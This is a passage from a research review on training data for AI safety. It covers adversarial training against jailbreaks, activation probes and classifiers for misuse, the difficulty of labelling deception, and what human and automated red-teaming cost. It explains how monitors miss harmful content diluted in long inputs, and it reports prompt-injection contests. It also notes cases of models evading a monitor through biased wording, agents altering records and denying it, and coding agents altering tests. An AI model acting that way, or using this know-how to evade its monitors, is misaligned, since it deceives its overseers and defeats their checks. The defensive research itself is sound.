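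For their method, distributional adversarial training, the researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from an existing collection and generated 1,000 prompts for each. They tried every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge model score the answers for harm, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 of the 100,000 candidates. They then attacked the embeddings of these prompts and trained the model to make the harmful response less likely and a refusal more likely. An extra term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

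The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against versions of Llama 3 8B. The requests came from a different collection than the training behaviours.

| Version | Search over text | Rewriting by another model | Random changes | Repeated plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
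| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Attacks on deeper layers | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| *MixAT* with searched text | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding attacks | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

(Circuit breakers are a defence that redirects the internal states that lead to harmful answers.) In Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after embedding training, 75% after *MixAT* and 18% after the new method. The protected Llama scored 46.4% on a test of needless refusals, compared with 66.0% for the original. The other versions trained on embedding or deeper-layer attacks scored about the same.

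Better coverage can't replace the search. The version trained only on diffusion prompts resisted most such prompts but failed on 88% of requests under random changes. Adding embedding attacks to the training reduced that figure to zero.

Distributional adversarial training's lead over *MixAT* depends almost entirely on the test's diffusion prompts, which were generated by the same method as its training data. The other four attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of requests against *MixAT* (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and at least 8% against the new method. In Qwen, they succeeded on 5–7% against *MixAT* and 5–8% against the new method. On attacks that don't resemble its training data, then, the new method was no better than *MixAT*.

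The diffusion prompts still revealed a weakness in the older defences. Diffusion prompts that worked on one model also worked on others more often than prompts from two competing attacks did, which suggests that they exploit something common in language rather than a quirk of one model. But Hu and colleagues did not test the simple rewordings and translations that motivated their work, and all five attacks were automated, so the results are weak evidence about human attackers.

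Two further experiments on Llama support the emphasis on coverage. When the number of different training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The model resisted 78% of attacks after training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 candidates, compared with 39% after training on the 16 least effective. A single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, so it protected the model better than the 16 least effective prompts did. Most of the expense of such a dataset may therefore come from testing candidates rather than writing them.

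### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their training objective can be from the real one:

|R_real − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

R_gen is the average worst-case loss when the prompts come from the generator instead of real language. M is the largest absolute value the worst-case loss can take. ε measures how unfaithful the generator is. It is the total variation distance between the real prompts that lead to a given harmful response and the generated ones, averaged over harmful responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect imitation to 1 for no overlap.

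If a quantity lies between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. Applying this to each harmful response and averaging over the responses proves the bound.

A small ε still allows complete failure on rare prompts. Suppose M is 1 and the generator imitates real prompts perfectly, except that it never produces one kind, which makes up 1% of them. Then ε is 0.01, and the two risks can differ by at most 0.02. A model could have the best possible loss, −1, on every other prompt and the worst possible loss, +1, on the missing kind. Its generated risk would be −1 and its real risk −0.98, which is the largest difference the bound allows. An attacker who discovers this can send only prompts of the missing kind, so their rarity among real prompts offers no protection.

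Nobody knows ε for real language either. Estimating it would require a representative sample of real prompts that lead to harmful responses, and rare kinds would be missing from that sample too. By the 3/n rule, a kind that doesn't appear in a sample of 3,000 could still make up 0.1% of all such prompts. The tail contains many of these rare kinds, so their contributions to ε can add up. The generator also learned from existing text, so it is likely to imitate the most common prompts best.

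The experiment with 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour does not test the bound, although Hu and colleagues present it as evidence for their theorem. It varied the number of samples from one generator, while ε depends on how faithful the generator is. The training set also differs from the distribution in the theorem, because the researchers kept only the most effective 1.6% of candidates. The theorem assumes the search finds the true worst case for every prompt, so it doesn't bound the search error.

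The most important gap for costly cases is that the theorem assumes harmful responses occur in training as often as they do in real language, but the researchers took theirs from a list of 100 behaviours. If a kind of harm is missing from that list, the generator produces no prompts for it, however small ε is. The training texts were also at most 128 tokens long, too short for a weeks-long conversation or an agent's record of its work.

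## Can a monitor be trained without real examples of what it must catch?

A monitor learns from positives (texts it should flag) and negatives (texts it should let through). Ordinary traffic supplies almost unlimited negatives, but positives are scarce. Few users attempt serious crimes, so a developer has to search a great deal of traffic to find one who does. Nuclear weapon design is secret, so the people who build a monitor for it may never see a real example. And an AI system that deceives its developers in pursuit of its own goals may not yet have appeared outside tests.

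Developers without real examples train monitors on substitutes, such as requests written by experts or by a language model. Whether this works depends on how the substitutes differ from real examples and whether anyone can check those differences.

### How a probe scores a text

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state at that point. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then averages the scores over all n tokens and converts the average into a probability:

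p = σ( (1/n) Σ w·x_j + b )

Here x_j is the internal state at token j, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to lower the loss on labelled texts:

loss = −[ℓ × ln p + (1 − ℓ) × ln(1 − p)]

The label ℓ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful text adds about 0.1 to the loss if p = 0.9 and about 4.6 if p = 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

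Probes need little extra computation because the language model computes its internal states anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than having a language model check the same text. Some probes first pass each state through a small neural network. Attention probes also learn how much weight to give each token in the average.

### Short inputs in training, long ones in the test

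The Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using some kinds of input for training and keeping others for the test.

| Kind of input | In the training data |
|---|---|
| Short harmless requests | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations with several turns | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Yes |
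| Long harmless inputs | No |
| Long attacks | No |
| Attacks using known tricks for getting round safeguards | No |
| Attacks rewritten by an automated red-teamer | No |

The team made the long inputs by surrounding short requests with public code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks were therefore also substitutes for real ones, so the test can't show how the probes handle long inputs from actual attackers.

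Averaging hides a short harmful passage in a long text. In an invented example, 50 harmful tokens score +4 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with an average above zero. In a text of 100 tokens the average is +1.5, so the probe flags it. In a text of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.75, and in one of 900,000 it is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless text. This failure differs from the length shortcut described earlier, because these probes had no long training texts to learn that shortcut from.

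The highest single score is +4 in all three texts, so a probe that takes the maximum instead of the average would flag them all. But every harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If each one has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

The team's preferred design is a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest average. The team also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 candidates, it had also produced a design based on the maximum.

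| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-teamer's attacks missed | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| One of the plain-maximum probes | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
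| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The internal states for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the team's chips, so engineers had to build a system to move them in and out. Training on long inputs gave a test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's design, which was trained only on short inputs. The error bars are wide, so this small difference may be noise.

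A change in design thus provided nearly all the benefit of the expensive training examples. The team still needed long test examples to discover that the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. AlphaEvolve's search also used some long inputs to compare candidates, but the window design, which reached 2.64%, did not come from that search.

The redesign left other weaknesses. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can have an error of about 2.5% and still miss a quarter or more of the multi-turn attacks. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more might have helped. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for this task, also missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the red-teamer's attacks, so some of these attacks are probably just hard to recognise. The best results came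 from sending Gemini only the inputs on which the probe was unsure, fewer than a tenth of the total. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone.

### Dilution in larger classifiers

Instead of a probe, many developers use a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 such classifiers, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. It placed short samples in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful samples that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% on average.

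The researchers also filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful sample, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution accounts for most of the loss seen with harmless text. In the six models the team examined, attention on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. This resembles what happens in a linear probe that averages token scores, although these classifiers don't average them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did not collapse in this way, and still caught 69% at the greatest length, compared with 84% at the shortest.

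As a remedy, the researchers split each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each chunk and flagged the whole text if any chunk was unsafe, which again resembles taking a maximum. Across six classifiers and five tests, this raised the average detection score by about 22 points without retraining, although the classifiers had to process more text. The method works best when a harmful passage makes sense on its own. It can miss harm that comes from combining two distant passages, because no single chunk contains both.

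### From synthetic text to real conversations

Padding a request with code changes the form of a known danger. Having a language model write all the positive training examples and then using the monitor on real conversations is a bigger step.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training texts. When the researchers simply asked it for examples, certain words showed whether a text was high-stakes, and a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. So they had GPT-4o invent varied situations first, then write requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

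They then tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with six existing datasets, five of them from real sources such as medical records. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes text scores higher than a random low-stakes one. The best probe averaged above 0.95 on the datasets used to compare designs. But when they set the threshold to falsely flag only 1% of low-stakes texts, the probe caught just 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

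Adding only 32 examples from the test sources, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probes. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic texts still helped when 256 of these examples were available.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped texts it labelled ambiguous. The results therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases, although the researchers' hand labels for a sample mostly matched its labels. In this study, averaging worked better than taking the maximum. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, but a request for an attack may take up one sentence, so a developer needs to know how the danger appears in a text before choosing a design.

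Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of synthetic and real training data in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model, using over a million chunks of agents' conversations labelled by a language model. The chunks came from an automated red-teaming campaign, from deployment and from two outside companies.

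In one experiment, the team trained the probe on two sets of similar size, one with about 325,000 chunks from the synthetic campaign and the other with about 316,000 from all the sources. The scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and cover only thresholds at which the probe flags at most 10% of harmless chunks.

| Training data | Score on new synthetic conversations | Score on deployment and outside companies' conversations |
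|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Replacing some synthetic training examples with others raised the score on the harder test by 0.138 and lowered the score on synthetic conversations by only 0.007. A lab that tested only on synthetic conversations would have picked the wrong training set because it scored slightly higher there.

Differences between the campaign's conversations and those from elsewhere lowered the score more than the simulated tools did, though the experiment doesn't show which differences mattered. In another comparison, a probe trained on conversations in which a language model imitated the tools' replies scored 0.892 on conversations with working tools, while one trained with working tools scored 0.903. For this monitor, a lab could therefore save most of the cost of working environments.

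The full probe is much stronger than the earlier ones. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model used as a monitor. It also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi did (10.8% against 7.2%), but it still performed better when the team compared them across a range of thresholds. The team trained directly on conversations of up to about 221,000 tokens, so training on inputs of that length is now feasible.

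In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, and the attacker could not adapt to the probe. The team also inspected chunks that the probe had flagged but the language model had labelled harmless, in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. Many of these chunks seemed harmful, suggesting that some of the labels were wrong.

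### Training from a handful of positives

Reflection AI had thousands of harmful conversations to learn from, but a lab that has just discovered a new kind of failure may have only three. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) simulated this shortage using two tasks with plenty of data, recognising spam and dishonest answers. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared using an equal number of negatives with using all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

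Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly disappeared. More examples of the common class helped here, whereas discarding them worked better for the bird and celebrity photographs. One likely reason is that the probe learned from the negatives how varied harmless text can be. The linear probes also gave both classes equal total weight and penalised large parameters, which can stop the effect of extra weight from fading.

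The researchers then had a language model write more positives based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of positives that the best probes caught rose by about 10 percentage points. Making ten or twenty times as many positives lowered performance, especially when they started with very few real ones. Some generated spam messages were very similar to each other, and the probes seem to have learned the language model's style.

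This warning is consistent with the success of GPT-4o's high-stakes texts, which started from many different invented situations rather than copies of a few messages. But a developer can invent varied situations only for a danger it understands. Spam is also a simple concept that language models already know well. Three examples of an unfamiliar failure might have nothing in common that a probe could detect, and a language model that doesn't understand the failure can't write good variations of it.

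### When the real examples are secret

Anthropic faced a different shortage when it built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The people who could recognise a dangerous question worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They could not share classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

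NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, keeping it at a level of secrecy that allowed them to share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on generated test prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this several times. The experts passed on a description of the danger and corrections to synthetic examples, but no real cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that synthetic prompts were used for training as well as testing.

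In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If a share h of the prompts was harmful, all the errors came from the 5.2% of those that the classifier missed:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 prompts, which would mean about 80 were harmless. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%, and that limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

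In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic said the classifier still performed well on real traffic but gave no rates. The only correct detection it described in detail was of prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. This is useful evidence because they had not written their prompts to test the classifier. But it can't show how many real attempts to build a weapon the classifier would miss, and there may be too few such attempts for anyone ever to measure that.

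### When nobody can confirm the label

The NNSA could at least say whether a prompt was dangerous, but no one has the authority to say whether an AI system is being deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. False statements are easy to find, but the label also depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

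Some apparent deception may be a habit learned in training. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or training may just have taught it to write that way about some people. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

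The model may also be playing a role. One scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a guard at a secure facility under the White House who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but also described its own posture and expression, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI researcher would. Tyagi and Heimersheim took their honesty examples from MASK, so their probes may detect role-play as much as lying.

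A prompt may even change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, its false answers were honest mistakes, and treating them as lies would train a probe on wrong labels.

Researchers can label deception by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But if a model deceives the user without writing down its intent, this method labels the answer honest. A probe trained on those labels may learn to detect only written plans, and the test would not reveal this flaw because its labels come from the same method.

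Researchers could also train a false belief into a model so that they know what it believes, but to check that the training worked, they would again have to find out what the model believes. Agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, as when an agent alters financial records and then denies it. However, Lynch and colleagues observed altered records in invented scenarios, so the agents may have been role-playing.

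According to Smith and colleagues, a detector trained on simple lies might work well on strategic deception, but no one could currently demonstrate that it does. This matters because a developer would need good evidence before acting on an alarm, for example by withdrawing a model that behaves well in every other test. Smith and colleagues suggest that a narrower target may be more practical for now, such as a coding agent that alters tests so that its program passes. Engineers can check whether that happened without determining what the model believed.

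## What do human red-teamers find that automated ones miss?

Red-teaming supplies many of the failures that labs train on, whether people or programs do the searching. What matters for training is the cost of each new kind of failure:

cost per new kind = (F + n × c) / k

F is the cost of setting up the search, n is the number of attempts, c is the cost of each attempt, and k is the number of different kinds of failure found. Most published tests count successes rather than k, even though a hundred successes with the same trick raise k by only one.

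### What the two kinds of search cost

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on AI agents, or roughly $140 an hour. The experts used indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads.

Human red-teamers may spend many hours on a strong defence and find only a handful of ways past it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get past its monitors for weapons-related requests. Participants had eight target questions, and a find counted as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five. They made 13 high-risk finds against an older system in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000, and two against a newer system in 226,000, or one in 113,000.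 Four of the finds against the older system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each, while the only such find against the newer one took 100 hours. With so few finds, the difference in rates could be chance. If both systems had been equally weak, the newer one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 finds about a quarter of the time.

Automated attempts are much cheaper than human ones. In *AIRTBench* (2025), language models attacked AI systems in security challenges at an average cost of $0.13 to $6.70 per run, depending on the model. Failed runs cost up to $133, far more than successful ones, so the cost of each successful attack has to include the failed runs.

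The fixed cost of an automated red-teamer can also be very large. For *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one for OpenAI with about as much computing as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Few organisations could afford that, but OpenAI can spread the cost over every attack the system produces.

### Why success rates per attempt mislead

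*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons not to compare people and programs by their success per attempt. People in open competitions range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, so their average success rate is a poor measure of what the best can do. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts, which can lower their success rate without making them less useful.

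Suppose a person succeeds on 3% of attempts and makes 50, while a program succeeds on 0.1% and makes 10,000 (all four figures are invented). If every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 78% for the person and over 99.99% for the program. But if the program keeps repeating one trick, its attempts aren't independent and its chance may be much lower.

A public competition shows how uneven human skill is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI labs and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeding 8,648 times. The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success, not counting the organisers' costs or the participants' unpaid hours.

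Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, but this doesn't show that participants kept finding new failures, because a trick that works can succeed again in another scenario or on another model. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the five groups, a single person wrote every attack. A lab that hired ten average participants could easily have missed all four of them.

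Attacks that worked on strong models also revealed more widely shared weaknesses. The 44 collected attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

### A paid test before and after training

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, a user shouldn't be able to make the model reveal a PIN that the operator has told it to keep secret. During training, another language model wrote attacks and revised them based on GPT-5-Mini's responses. The researchers tested GPT-5-Mini with human attackers, automated attackers and fixed sets of attacks.

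The team then hired 127 remote workers across the United States, about half of whom had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. It asked each of them to attack ten combinations of a system and a task type. Besides base pay, each combination had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 workers, which was shared by those who succeeded. A lone winner could take all of it, so workers had a reason to persist with hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

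| System | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the worker succeeded | Success per attempt | Bounty money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini before training | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% | $83 |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | $256 |
| After training, with a monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% | $423 |

The last column divides the $30 by the share of tasks on which workers succeeded, and leaves out base pay. Training roughly tripled the cost of each failure that workers found, so the next round of examples for the same model would cost more.

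Across 16 tests, most of them with fixed attacks, the average share of attacks that the model withstood also rose, from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, it rose from 44% to 100%. Workers who could adapt their attacks still succeeded on about one task in nine, so the perfect score on the internal set did not mean the problem was solved.

For the automated test, the team trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, but more slowly with the monitor. Human red-teamers' success rate also fell with the monitor, from 11.7% to 7.1%, although that drop is small enough to be partly chance. Both adaptive tests therefore suggest that the monitor helps, whereas on the fixed tests it seemed to offer little benefit for its cost. The automated attacker was never run against the untrained model, so its results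 can't confirm how much the training helped.

This experiment can't show whether people find different kinds of failure. The researchers chose all 19 task types in advance, so the workers could only look for new ways to break known rules.

### Why generators repeat themselves

Developers often train automated red-teamers with reinforcement learning, and the usual reward encourages repetition. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had a model write 16 attacks for each harmful request. An attack earned 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't, and training then strengthened or weakened each attack according to its advantage:

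A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

If two of the 16 attempts succeed, each has an advantage of about 2.6, whether they use the same trick or different ones. An approach that works slightly more often therefore becomes more common, earns more rewards and becomes more common still.

Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, the average distance in three training runs was only 61% to 63% of what it had been before training. Meanwhile, success on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so a team that tracked only success would have seen steady progress.

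Two simpler measures showed the same trend. The share of near-duplicates rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%. Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families, and one family made up none of the untrained model's 20 successes but 63% of the successes late in training. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from nearly 40% to about 30%. Tava didn't test a different reward, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reward caused the loss.

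The obvious remedy is to pay for variety. Tava cites several methods that do this, such as rewarding attacks that differ from earlier attempts. In a simplified form, the reward could be

r = s × (1 + λ × d)

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the distance from the closest earlier attack, and λ sets how much variety counts. Multiplying by s keeps the attacker from earning rewards for original nonsense. It can still increase d by rewording an old trick, so the measure of distance has to reflect how an attack works as well as its wording.

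OpenAI used a different remedy for GPT-Red. In early experiments with a single defending model, attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so no single trick would work on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that broke one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. The paper's claim that GPT-Red produces varied attacks against the same target is based on the researchers' impressions rather than a measurement like Tava's.

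### Turning one find into a thousand examples

A lab can make an expensive human find go further by having a language model write variations of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, introduced this approach as a way to react to attacks after release:

1. Collect one or a few successful attacks of a new kind.
2. Have a language model apply the same trick to many other harmful requests.
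3. Retrain the monitor on these variations together with harmless requests.
4. Test it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions.

The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack, starting with one example of each and making 1,000 attempts at a variation per kind. The best method, retraining a monitor that screens requests, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold and that of altered versions the monitor had not trained on more than 15-fold. When the researchers trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests, compared with about 1.3% after training on the variations.

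Peng and colleagues applied each trick to many different requests, which may be why using so many variations did not backfire as it did in Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment.

Even the altered versions belonged to the six original kinds of attack, so these results don't show protection against a new kind. A later system, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), learned to detect simple kinds of attack after two updates, but learned harder ones more slowly and often less completely.

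The best evidence from real use comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from at least 30 confirmed examples of a new threat. Language models turn them into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system retrains and tests the monitor. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and human staff took over.

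The researchers followed six of the threats over six rounds of training. Three were new disguises for familiar requests, and three were subjects the monitor had never covered. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed threats and false alarms. A score of 100 means there were neither.

| Threat, in order of training | Original monitor | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
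|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, all earlier rounds together had raised the score by an average of 7 points, while training on the threat itself added 36. The final monitor also scored 92 to 97 on separate test sets that the researchers built from published attacks using the same three disguises. Training on one kind of attack therefore helped the monitor detect other examples of that kind, but helped only slightly with the next kind.

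Someone still has to discover each new kind of disguise. Sangfor's staff collect them from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. The system also searches traffic for unfamiliar subjects, but it alerts reviewers only when it has found at least 30 similar conversations, so a rarer threat may never reach them that way.

### The case for automated red teams

OpenAI's results are the strongest challenge to the idea that people find what programs miss. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but replaced the human attacks with model-generated ones. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model with one try and no chance to practise on the target, did about as well as the human participants. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios. It also achieved all three of its goals, including changing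 a price, against a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which withstood every recorded human attack from the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in those scenarios. A lab with enough computing power therefore no longer needs people to produce most of its training examples for this kind of attack.

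However, the comparison covers only scenarios that people had already designed, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new model, so GPT-5.6's perfect score doesn't show how well the model would do against the same people today. Wallace and colleagues' main example of a novel strategy also shares its name with the most successful of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human competition. Although GPT-Red may well have discovered the strategy independently, people had used it too.

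GPT-5.6 was also less robust against whole scenarios and classes of attack that OpenAI had held back from its training. It withstood between just over 50% and 89% of those attacks, depending on the set.

Automated red-teamers also have some of the same gaps as the training sets they are meant to improve. GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks over several turns and on getting models to give forbidden information. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that its developers neither trained nor tested specifically for languages other than English. They also relied on automatic judges, although recognising some of the harms takes specialist knowledge. However many attempts a program makes, it can't identify a successful attack if it can't tell whether the answer is dangerous.

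Labs still pay for human testing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition had run six times by August 2026, and Reflection AI was co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other leading labs.

The best human testers now often use automated tools. In a further test of Anthropic's monitors, bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal attacks, but Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

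Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks from their seven experts and two automated methods, and counted a task as broken if any attack worked. Fixed attacks had never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in their agent test, but the pooled attacks broke 14.3% of its banking tasks. A lab that keeps such a pool can also calculate the human team's cost per failure that only people found. If the automated methods can reproduce nearly all the failures that people found, the lab can move its experts to languages, subjects and situations that the automated methods have never tried.

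## What do robotics and self-driving cars show about simulated rare events?

Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars have dealt with expensive training examples for longer than developers of language models have. They can't wait for a child to run in front of a test car or stage the event with a real child, so they simulate it. A simulator is a program that calculates what a machine would sense and what would happen after each of its actions. It is expensive to build, but each additional near-collision then costs little more than the computing.

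### Closing the gap between simulator and reality

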